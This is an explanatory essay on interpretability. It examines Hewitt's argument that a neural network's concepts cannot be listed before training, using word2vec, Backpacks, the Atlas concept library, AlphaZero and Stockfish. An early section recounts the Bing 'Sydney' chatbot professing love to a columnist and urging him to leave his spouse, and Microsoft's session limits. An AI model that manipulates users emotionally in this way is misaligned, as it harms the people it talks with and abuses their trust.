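# Why a model's high-level concepts are hard to specify in advance, and what designers can build in instead

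## The claim that designers cannot name a model's concepts in advance

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the arithmetic that leads from input to output and supply many examples, but an automatic procedure sets the parameters, adjusting them to reduce the network's errors. Between input and output, the network computes vectors of numbers, each of which is a representation of the input. A concept is a property of inputs that people or models use to group and predict things, such as the colour of a bird's wing or sarcasm in a sentence. An intervention is a change to an internal component, such as the value that stands for a concept, made to change the output. It gives control if it changes one behaviour predictably and leaves the rest as it was.

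In his Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) argues that designers cannot reliably say before training which concepts they will want to measure or adjust. He therefore expects that trying to gain control by choosing the important concepts in advance and building the network around them is likely to go badly. He thinks designers do better to build in adjustable components that acquire their meaning during training. He makes this argument in a few sentences to motivate a language model architecture called the Backpack.

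### The Pentium and Sydney

Hewitt starts with two faulty products. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. The Pentium uses a variant of long division. At each step, it looks up the next digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. The errors occurred because five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, puts the chance of hitting a bad entry at about one in nine billion random divisions. Intel corrected the table and replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

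How the entries went missing is still disputed. Intel blamed a script that dropped them before they reached the chip, and *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a December 1994 article, also describes five entries that Intel omitted by accident. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmless, and the pattern fits a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table ends. To fix the table, Intel put a 2 in every unused cell instead of filling in only five, which smoothed the table's jagged edge and cut the number of circuit rows in use from 112 to 74.

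None of this weakens Hewitt's point. The mathematics of division determines which digits each cell may hold, so anyone can check the cells one by one, and engineers can correct the table without changing the rest of the processor. Tim Coe, an engineer outside Intel, used the processor's wrong answers to work out which entries were faulty.

The other product is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. In February 2023 (Hewitt's text has 2022), the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with the chatbot, which wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his spouse. Microsoft said that trouble tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions, because very long chats could confuse the model, GeekWire reported. Microsoft also said that the model tended to answer in the tone of the questions, which led to "a style we didn't intend", according to a statement quoted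 in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. These explanations describe the circumstances of the failure without identifying a part of the model that caused it.

To address the fault, Microsoft limited chats to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post to early users. The limits kept people away from the conditions in which the fault appeared but did not repair the model itself. Hewitt notes that Microsoft could also have repeated its safety training, but this would have changed many or all of the model's parameters, could have had effects elsewhere, and might not have fixed the fault.

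The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbot, because a division, unlike a conversation, has an exact correct answer. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had a "designed tone" in mind and had not "entirely" envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment. So Microsoft lacked both an exact statement of the right behaviour and a component to repair. Hewitt concedes something similar when he writes that a language model's behaviour derives from trillions of words of text and not directly from anyone's specification.

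### Word2vec and structure that nobody specified

Hewitt's simplest example of structure that comes from data is word2vec, which turns words into vectors and is small enough to write out in full. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013).

Every word $w$ in the vocabulary has a vector $e_w$, typically a few hundred numbers long. In the version called continuous bag-of-words, the model receives the words on either side of a gap and has to predict the missing one. It averages the vectors of the surrounding words into a single vector $v$. Then it scores every word in the vocabulary by the dot product $v \cdot e_w$, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Such a score is a logit: the number a model gives to a possible output before it turns the scores into probabilities. In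 Hewitt's presentation the conversion is

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(v \cdot e_w)}{\sum_{u}\exp(v \cdot e_u)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the word that really stood in the gap more probable. The objective contains nothing about gender, capital cities or the past tense.

A designer could predict from this objective that words which often occur together will get vectors with a large dot product, but it is much harder to predict that relations between words will become directions. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) had already reported this in an earlier kind of neural language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman"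 is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and adding it to another word's vector is a small intervention on gender.

To measure the effect, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar, and accepted an answer only if the nearest vector was that of the exact word expected. Skip-gram, the variant of word2vec that predicts the surrounding words from the middle one, correctly answered 55 per cent of the meaning questions and 59 per cent of the grammar questions. On a subset of the questions that used only common words, longer vectors and more training text raised the score of the other variant, continuous bag-of-words, from 13.4 per cent (50 numbers per word, 24 million words of text) to 50.4 per cent (600 numbers per word, 783 million words).

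The result depends partly on a rule that excludes the question's own words from the search for the nearest vector. Hewitt acknowledges that without this rule, the nearest vector is one of those words. Some answers are also wrong. In the table he reprints, the model completes "copper is to Cu as uranium is to" with "plutonium". Mikolov and colleagues also knew about the linear pattern from the earlier work and chose their architectures to preserve it, so although nobody specified which relations the model should learn, its designers influenced the form those relations took.

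Theory has since caught up with part of the surprise. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, suppose that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine) and that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \sum_{k} \log P^{(k)}\big(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\big)$$

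The left side measures how much more often words $i$ and $j$ occur together than they would by chance. On the right, $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is word $i$'s value on attribute $k$, and $P^{(k)}$ is the factor by which the two words' values on that attribute raise or lower the chance that they occur together. Vectors that reproduce these sums are linear in the attributes, apart from a constant. The attributes of "king" minus those of "man" plus those of "woman" equal those of "queen", so the same equation holds for the vectors. This account also fits a surprising earlier finding that the analogies still hold when researchers remove from the text every pairing that exemplifies the relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman".

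Someone with this theory in 2013 could have predicted the straight lines. But the theory takes the attributes as given and has no method for listing them before looking at the text, and this limitation is what matters for Hewitt's purposes.

### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Hewitt's argument runs as follows.

1. The high-level concepts that people might want to measure or adjust are ones the network learns from data.
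2. A designer who names the concepts first restricts what the data can teach, which is likely to lower performance.
3. A named concept may still not give control, because the model may learn to use it in a way the designer did not predict.
4. Designers should therefore fix the form of the adjustable components and let training supply their meaning.

The three premises are empirical, and Hewitt hedges two of them ("likely", "perhaps"). Each could fail separately.

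Word2vec and Hewitt's earlier work on grammar with Christopher Manning both support the claim that networks learn the relevant concepts from data. Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear transformation of a language model's word vectors that would make the squared distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. For one layer of BERT, a language model not trained on such trees, the distances recovered 82.5 per cent of the trees' connections, compared with 59.8 per cent for a baseline with a randomly initialised layer.

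But linguists had names for these grammatical relations long before BERT, and everyone had names for gender and capital cities, so the premise cannot mean that people lack the words. The defensible version is that nobody can write a list of concepts in advance and trust it to contain what the network will need, or predict how the network will encode the concepts on it. A counterexample would be a task for which designers listed, before training, concepts that covered everything in the input relevant to the target, and knew that the list was complete.

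Refuting the claim about performance would require models with a fixed concept set that match unrestricted models of the same size, trained on the same data, over a range of tasks. A single success would not be enough, since Hewitt claims only a tendency. Hewitt's alternative, which fixes the model's form instead of its concepts, also restricts the network. For example, the Backpack builds its output as a weighted sum of fixed word vectors, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such sums may be too limited where the senses of words interact in more complicated ways. The case for the alternative depends on whether it reduces performance less than a concept list does, which could differ from one task to another.

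The claim that a model may use a named concept in unforeseen ways is easy to support and hard to refute, because it is only about what can happen. One cause is leakage, where a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept it is named for. In practice, the evidence against the claim would be a record of interventions on named concepts, over many inputs outside the training data, that changed the output as the names would suggest and changed nothing else.

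Hewitt's conclusion is a recommendation that assumes training will give the components meanings people can recognise and want to use, though he doesn't state this assumption at this point. His mathematics guarantees only that turning a component up or down has a reliable effect, because in a Backpack the context decides how much of the component enters the prediction while its contribution per unit stays the same. A component can have a reliable effect and still represent a jumble of unrelated things. If trained components regularly came out like that, the recommendation would be poor even if all the premises were true.

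Designers can also change a finished model without special components by retraining it lightly on examples of the desired change. A built-in component is worth adding only if it works better than this. Hewitt tested a simple form of such retraining and was surprised that it did quite well against techniques researchers had designed for precise edits. Edits through the Backpack did better still.

### What a designer can fix

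"Specifying a concept" runs several decisions together, and much of the disagreement about Hewitt's argument becomes easier to follow once they are apart.

A designer can fix the **form** of a computation, meaning which quantities exist and how they combine. Word2vec, for example, gives every word one vector and computes the score as a dot product. A designer can also fix the **list** of concepts, for example by requiring a bird classifier to have one value for wing colour and another for beak shape. Finally, a designer can fix the **meaning** of each concept, usually through labelled examples that show the value it should take.

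For the Pentium's table Intel fixed all of this, down to the digit in each cell, which is why a wrong digit was recognisably wrong. Word2vec has a fixed form and nothing more. Between them lie designs such as the generalised additive model, an old statistical method that adds up a separate curve for each input:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Here the designer chooses the inputs and decides that the curves $f_i$ are added together, and the data determine the shape of each curve. In a concept bottleneck model, people also supply the concept labels. The model first predicts these named concepts, then uses those predictions to produce its final output.

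Even labels specify only half of a concept's meaning. They tie a value to the inputs that should produce it (this bird has red wings, that one does not), but they don't determine how the rest of the network uses that value. Hewitt's worry about unforeseen use concerns this second half. His own design constrains that half instead. The architecture keeps a component's effect on the output constant, and training determines what that effect is.

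A designer could also name in advance only the concepts they are sure of, and leave room for others. Hewitt's brief statement of the argument does not cover this case.

### Building in and analysing afterwards

All of these decisions come before training, whereas much of the research on understanding networks starts with a finished model. Hewitt calls the two approaches understanding by design and understanding through discovery. His work on grammatical trees belongs to discovery, because BERT was already trained and the transformation that revealed the trees was not part of it.

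Gao and colleagues, who surveyed language models with built-in interpretability, count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the model's computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. They call this criterion causal necessity. A sparse autoencoder does not meet it because it is a second network, trained on a model's activations to approximate them as sums of a few learned features. Interventions on the parts of a finished model give firmer evidence, but Gao and colleagues consider the results so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

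Some designs are borderline cases for this test. They send part of the information through named concepts and the rest through a residual channel, a path to the output outside those concepts. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as intrinsic, but accept that the named concepts no longer explain everything the model does.

A component can lie on the computation path whether its meaning came from people, as in a concept bottleneck model with a list from human experts, or from training, as in a Backpack. The survey therefore also arranges designs by how much of the structure people define. Additive models are towards the human-defined end and recent sparse networks towards the data-driven end, and the survey describes a shift over time towards data-driven designs. Hewitt recommends this direction, but there is little evidence for it at large scale because most of these architectures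 have been tested only at small or moderate scale. Gao and colleagues also warn that sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning, since a feature in a sparse network may still respond to several unrelated things.

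## Why a concept list written in advance is incomplete

A designer who writes the list despite Hewitt's warning must make it complete and define each entry clearly enough for people to label examples with it. Even a short list for a narrow task can fail to meet the requirement for clear definitions, because many ordinary concepts have no sharp boundary.

### Concepts without sharp boundaries

Ludwig Wittgenstein's classic example, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), is the word "game". Chess, football, patience and a child throwing a ball at a wall have no single feature in common that makes them all games. Some games have winners and losers and some don't, and skill matters in some and luck in others. Wittgenstein called these overlapping similarities family resemblance, because members of a family may share a build or a way of walking although no trait is common to all of them.

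Nobody can write a rule for a concept like this in the form "something is a game if and only if...". Labelled examples avoid the need for a rule, since a person can recognise a game without being able to define one. But a yes-or-no label doesn't record how good an example something is, and near the edge of a category the label depends on who gives it. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that membership of everyday categories comes in degrees. People found it natural to rate how good an example of a category each item was, and they rated a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. With Carolyn Mervis, she also found that the best examples tend to share the most features with other members of the category, which connects the ratings to family resemblance.

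Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, obtained a rough measure of such disagreement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, while checking Atlas, a library of concepts it had extracted from text. The researchers sampled 100 concepts from across the library and drew up a list of characteristic words for each, ranking words by

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

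which is how often word $w$ occurs in passages that have concept $c$, divided by how often it occurs in all passages. Nine people saw only these words. They wrote their own name for each concept and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the words formed a recognisable concept at all.

The 303 responses averaged 3.52. People saw a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases, gave the middle rating in 27 per cent and called the words noisy or incoherent in 17 per cent. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.43, where 1 would mean that all raters of a concept gave it the same score. For 53 per cent of the concepts, all the raters (typically three) agreed on whether it was coherent.

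These people saw only lists of words, often from technical fields, and would probably have agreed more if they had read the passages. Labellers also have a different task, which is to decide whether a particular passage or picture is an instance of a concept. Still, people can hardly label instances consistently if they can't agree that there is a concept to label.

A list of vague concepts can still be useful. A designer can average several people's labels or use a scale, which may be good enough for something like wing colour. The component then represents the average of those people's judgements, including their odd judgements on borderline cases, and the word on the list only approximates that average.

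### How long the list would have to be

An ornithologist might fill a page listing the features that distinguish one bird from another. A list for a language model would have to cover everything people write about, so its length would be a problem in itself.

One response is to keep the list short and let an algorithm choose it. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, start with the graph of categories in the English Wikipedia and a sample of text. They run a category's name or description through an already trained language model to get a vector, scale it to length 1, and measure how much the sample texts differ along it:

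$$V_T(c) = \text{Var}\big(\{\hat{c} \cdot g(t) : t \in T\}\big)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the vector for category $c$ and $g(t)$ is the model's vector for text $t$. A subcategory qualifies for the list if its variance exceeds its parent's by a set margin, because it then distinguishes the texts better. The search continues down the graph until it has 100 concepts.

This saves the designer from choosing, but Wikipedia's editors had already named all the candidates, and choosing among them requires a model that has finished training. The model's vectors have 384 numbers each, so a layer that passes on only what 100 concepts can express discards at least 284 independent directions. Bidusa and Markovitch retrain the later layers to compensate for the loss.

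Guide Labs tried to build a concept list broad enough for a general language model. Its researchers found existing lists unsuitable. A dictionary of 40,000 frequent words has no entries for ideas that take several sentences to express, and lists made for tasks such as detecting toxic comments are far too narrow. So the researchers built their own list, starting from text.

They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Because a long document can cover several unrelated subjects, they cut the documents into 44 million passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, then made up 10 to 15 short tags for each passage, covering its subject, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about finding rare Pokémon received tags including "video-games", "how-to", "neutral"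 and "random-generation". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

At this point the researchers wanted too many tags rather than too few, and cared less about accuracy, because later steps can merge duplicates but can't restore a concept that has no tag. They then used the same language model to rate each tag's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 2 or above as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. By that standard 97.5 per cent of the tags passed, and the average rating was 3.62.

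The researchers then merged similar tags. Another network turned every distinct tag into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups. This should put "missing pet" and "missing dog" in the same group. The language model scored each group's coherence, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 that failed. Some of these grouped tags by spelling instead of meaning, such as one containing "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar". The language model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Many of the resulting concepts overlapped, so the researchers linked those whose descriptions had very similar vectors, merged the linked ones and repeated the process with looser thresholds. The first round left about 39,000 concepts, and later rounds reduced that to just under 34,000.

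The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels, a number that depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the concepts in the text. They tried cluster counts from 100 to 100,000 and settled on 80,000 because coherence levelled off somewhere between 40,000 and 80,000, and adding more clusters began to split groups that belonged together. A different cluster count or merging threshold would have produced a different list. The mix of subjects also depends on the sample. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts because of what was in the documents, not because anyone judged it more important.

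About 33,606 of the labels came from this process. The researchers wrote the rest themselves as fixed lists: roughly 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). So they did specify labels in advance where they knew what they wanted to watch for, and those lists were short.

The last step, annotation, had to apply the vocabulary to 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, or about 11 billion passages. Guide Labs trained a smaller network for this on 2.3 million passages whose tags it had mapped to the final concepts. These examples showed only which concepts a passage had, so a missing label could mean that the concept was absent or that the tagger had overlooked it. Some precision was lost between the tags, each written for one passage, and the concepts applied to billions of passages. When the language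 model rated the smaller network's labels on 597,000 passages held back from training, the average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from the tags.

A language model wrote the names, so they could be fluent and still describe nothing that people recognise. The second phase of the human study tested this by asking eight people to rate how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. The raters didn't know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

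| Source of the name | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas (written by the language model) | 3.98 |
| Other people in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |
| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 |

In direct comparisons, the Atlas name had a 0.62 probability of beating a human-written one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). Its advantage was smaller for concepts whose words had seemed incoherent in the first phase, as expected if the names described real patterns and were not just plausible titles for any set of words.

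The rater study is decent evidence that the naming procedure works, but weak evidence about the library as a whole. It covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and Guide Labs acknowledges that it doesn't validate each concept and that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked. The study also didn't test whether the library is complete, because raters could reject a bad concept but had no way to notice a missing one.

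Guide Labs fixed its concept list, Atlas, before training the model that uses it, so Atlas is the closest thing to a counterexample to the view that nobody can write such a list in advance. But an already trained language model, rather than people, produced most of the list by extracting concepts from a sample of the new model's training text. Guide Labs also didn't treat the list as complete. In its scaling experiments, it gave its models about 101,000 unnamed components, three for every named one.

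### Concepts that people don't have

A longer list made in the same way would still contain only what someone, or a model trained on human writing, can put into words. Hewitt took up this limitation after his dissertation, with two colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). They assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts belong to both, some only to people and some only to machines. They expect that even the concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection.

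Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a language model in 2017. It got this name because its activity matched fairly well whether sentences in a standard test set were positive or negative. But the name leads people to assume that the unit will also track sentiment in cases nobody has checked. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it represents something that only overlaps with what people call sentiment. They then train new words into a language model.

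Existing language may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept this possibility, but they think long descriptions are too clumsy to be useful. Someone who had to spell out the meaning of "house" every time could not go on to build words like "houseboat" from it. Their claim is therefore that existing vocabulary lacks convenient words for some concepts, which is more modest than their paper's title suggests. But being able to write long descriptions doesn't help a designer much with a list written before training, because the designer still has to think of each concept in order to describe it.

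Chess offers a way to test whether machines have concepts that people haven't thought of, because people have studied the game for centuries and the best programs play far better than any human. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for concepts behind AlphaZero's plans.

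They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a direction in the network's vectors can represent it. To find one, they take the continuation that AlphaZero prefers in some position and compare it with an inferior one that its search also considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those for the inferior line. In outline, they solve

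$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the alternative at every step. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, pushes most entries to zero and keeps the concept concise. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Nobody has to name the concept or supply examples of it, because the search provides the lines to compare.

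Most vectors found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them. They showed another AI program positions that exemplify a concept it lacked, and favoured concepts that helped the program improve at such positions. They also kept only concepts containing information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. To decide where in the network to look, they ran 17,184 positions through it and counted how many independent directions the resulting vectors covered. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than grandmasters' games did. Its games covered fewer directions at the input, so more varied positions don't explain the difference.

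In one of the positions, Black's king is exposed, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on h5 and attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

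Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They were better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions to example positions than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

The study tested only four grandmasters, and comparing their scores before and after can't show why the scores rose. The grandmasters may have improved partly by learning to distrust the obvious move, which would help on puzzles chosen because AlphaZero plays differently from people. The concepts may also be less foreign than the phrase "machine-unique knowledge" suggests. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles, and they suspect that the difference lies in which ideas people consider relevant to a given position. If so, a list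 of human chess concepts could include all the familiar ideas and still lack the concept that explains the move. But the study kept only concepts that another learner could pick up, so it can't show how many others people couldn't learn.

Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts ought to be easier to put into words than AlphaZero's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, studies how much of a model's internal activity the model can put into words. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool measures how much each internal activation affects what the model eventually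 writes, averaged over many contexts, and so picks out the concepts the model is ready to express.

The representations it picks out form a small set, which the researchers call the J-space. The model can report them and use them flexibly in deliberate reasoning, but most of its processing happens outside this set. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers of the network. The J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in the model's activations, according to a second-hand figure in a blog post by the company Apolo.

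The study doesn't establish that the remaining activity consists of concepts people lack, because the lens detects what a model is ready to say, not what people have words for. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic compares the activity outside the set to the brain's unconscious control of posture and breathing. People can't observe those processes in themselves, yet physiologists have names for them. Much of what a language model does outside the J-space could be similarly routine, such as keeping track of grammar, and a linguist might easily name it.

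Guide Labs made its list by asking a language model what passages were about. A list made this way is likely to favour concepts that models readily express. If most of a model's computation doesn't rely on those concepts, the list could describe topics very well and still miss much of what determines the output.

### The case for shared concepts

This would matter less if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts as people. There is good evidence that they sometimes do, including from AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that AlphaZero developed in training, even though the program was given no human games or concepts.

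Two hypotheses generalize this. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that in most physical systems, only a small summary of the details in one place matters to anything far away. For instance, you can predict what a gas will do to the walls of its container from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the path of each molecule. These summaries are properties of the world, so a wide range of learners should find roughly the same ones, and Wentworth expects them to be largely the concepts people already use.

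In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger and more capable networks are further along. To compare two networks, they check whether the inputs that lie closest together in one also lie closest together in the other. By this measure, better language models were more similar to image models. The agreement was still low, reaching about 0.16 where 1 would be a perfect match. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference, and they allow that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge.

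More recent evidence is mixed. The Atlas naming study fits the optimistic view, because people looking at the same words preferred a language model's names to other people's. Guide Labs reports that its models' components matched their human labels more closely as training compute grew about a thousandfold. This shows that larger models are better at learning concepts they are taught, but it can't show that they would have arrived at those concepts unaided, since the labels were part of the training.

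Hewitt and colleagues reject the convergence view. They grant that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen once machines do things that people can't. They also point to adversarial examples, in which a change that means nothing to a person drastically alters a model's response. One meaningless word in a prompt, for example, can lead to a serious mistake. These examples suggest that models use distinctions people don't make. The argument about superhuman machines is weaker, because a machine could outplay people by calculating further with the same concepts. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability. Their count of directions in AlphaZero's network is better evidence for a difference in concepts, although it comes from the kind of specialised system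 that Huh and colleagues would exempt from the convergence view.

If the convergence hypotheses are right, at least for general-purpose models, a list of human concepts would be more likely to cover what a network needs, and a list that worked for one model would be worth trying on the next. Components that acquire their meaning in training would also be more likely to learn meanings people recognise, so convergence would help Hewitt's preferred design at least as much as it would help the list.

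Even if different networks converged on the same concepts, someone writing the list would still have to find tens of thousands of them and put them into words. Some could have boundaries as blurred as that of "game". Two networks could also converge on a concept that no person has.

Convergence in the sense that Huh and colleagues measure also leaves open how a network encodes its concepts. Their comparison depends on which inputs are close to each other, and closeness doesn't change if every vector is rotated in the same way. For any rotation $R$ and any two vectors $a$ and $b$,

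$$(Ra) \cdot (Rb) = a \cdot b$$

Two networks could therefore represent exactly the same similarities among inputs even though no single number in one corresponds to any single number in the other. A designer who wants one adjustable value for each concept would still have to build that in, through either labels or the network's structure.

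## What built-in structure costs in accuracy

Any structure a designer builds into a network rules out some functions the network could otherwise learn. Hewitt expects this to lower performance when the structure is a list of concepts. More generally, the effect on performance depends on whether the structure fits the task and how much training data the network has.

### When a restriction helps

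A trained model can be wrong because no setting of its parameters gives the right answers, or because a good setting exists but there was too little data to find it. A built-in restriction can rule out the good setting, but it also leaves fewer settings to choose from, so training needs less data to find the best one that remains.

Linear regression shows this trade-off exactly. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a model estimates the weights from $n$ examples by least squares. Leaving aside the noise, which no model could predict, its expected squared error on those inputs is $\sigma^2 p/n$. Now suppose a designer allows only $q$ of the weights to vary and fixes the others at zero. The error becomes

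$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 q}{n}$$

where $\delta^2$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data because some of the fixed weights should not have been zero. The restriction lowers the total error as long as

$$n < \frac{\sigma^2 (p-q)}{\delta^2}$$

If the restriction cuts 100 weights to 20, the noise variance is 1 and $\delta^2 = 0.01$, the two models have the same error at 8,000 examples. At 1,000 examples, the restricted model's error is 0.03 and the full model's is 0.10. At 100,000 examples, the restricted model's error is about ten times the full model's, because it cannot fall below 0.01.

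If the restriction is true, $\delta^2$ is zero and building it in improves accuracy however much data there is. The restricted model's error is always a fifth of the other model's, though the absolute difference shrinks as data accumulate.

Neural networks are more complicated, but Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, similarly describe their learning as narrowing down a set of candidate functions, where a network that starts with a smaller set may need fewer steps to reach the right one. They add that, without a full theory of how performance grows with scale, only experiments can settle the matter. The regression formula also doesn't account for computing time or ease of training. A restriction can slow each step of the calculation or make the network harder to train.

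### Sutton's argument and the test from chess

The best-known argument against building in human knowledge concerns computing power more than data. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI research keeps repeating the same pattern. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, and this helps at first, but later the system stops improving. A breakthrough then comes from a more general method that uses far more computation. His examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and speech recognition, where statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

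The regression formula can explain part of this pattern. Researchers test a restriction with the data and computers they have, and it passes. Ten years later they have many times more of both, and the same restriction limits their models' accuracy.

But a history of which methods succeeded isn't a controlled comparison, and Sutton doesn't separate true knowledge from knowledge that is only roughly true. He lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, but notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it builds in researchers' assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears.

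Chess has since provided a cleaner test. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Until 2020 it computed the scores with a function of chess concepts that experts had written by hand and tuned through test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a neural network that instead computes the score from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand. Its developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions.

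Both versions used the same kind of search, so they differed mainly in how they scored positions. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 per cent of the points, which is a lead of about 93 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. With more time per game and eight processor threads instead of one, the lead was 89.

The developers kept the hand-written function for five releases in case it could supply useful inputs to the network or the search. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, it never did. The function was "probably the best of its class" and took up about a quarter of the program's code, but it had become unimportant for playing strength, and the developers removed it in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki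 exploration*, a forum post. A player with a lead of that size is expected to score about 81 per cent of the points.

The growth from 93 to 250 points came partly from years of work on the network while the hand-written function stayed unchanged. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, removed that function and gained up to 27 points on its predecessor. But it also had a redesigned main network and a second, faster one, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the function.

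Chess suits a learned evaluation especially well because a program can generate as many positions as it needs. In the regression formula, $n$ is huge, so $\delta^2$ is almost all that matters. The experts' concepts were useful, but a fixed formula built from them left out distinctions that the network could learn.

Stockfish's developers still designed much of the program. They kept the search and chose a network in which a typical move changes only part of the calculation, which makes the network fast on ordinary processors. They fixed the network's structure and used training to determine what it looks for in a position, much as Hewitt recommends.

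### Restrictions that are known to be true

Much of the knowledge in Sutton's examples was approximate, whereas physics supplies restrictions that hold exactly. If you rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network $f$ is equivariant if it respects such a symmetry for every transformation $g$ and every input $x$:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

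A designer can guarantee rotational symmetry through the network's architecture. The alternative, data augmentation, is to train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples until it has approximately learned the symmetry.

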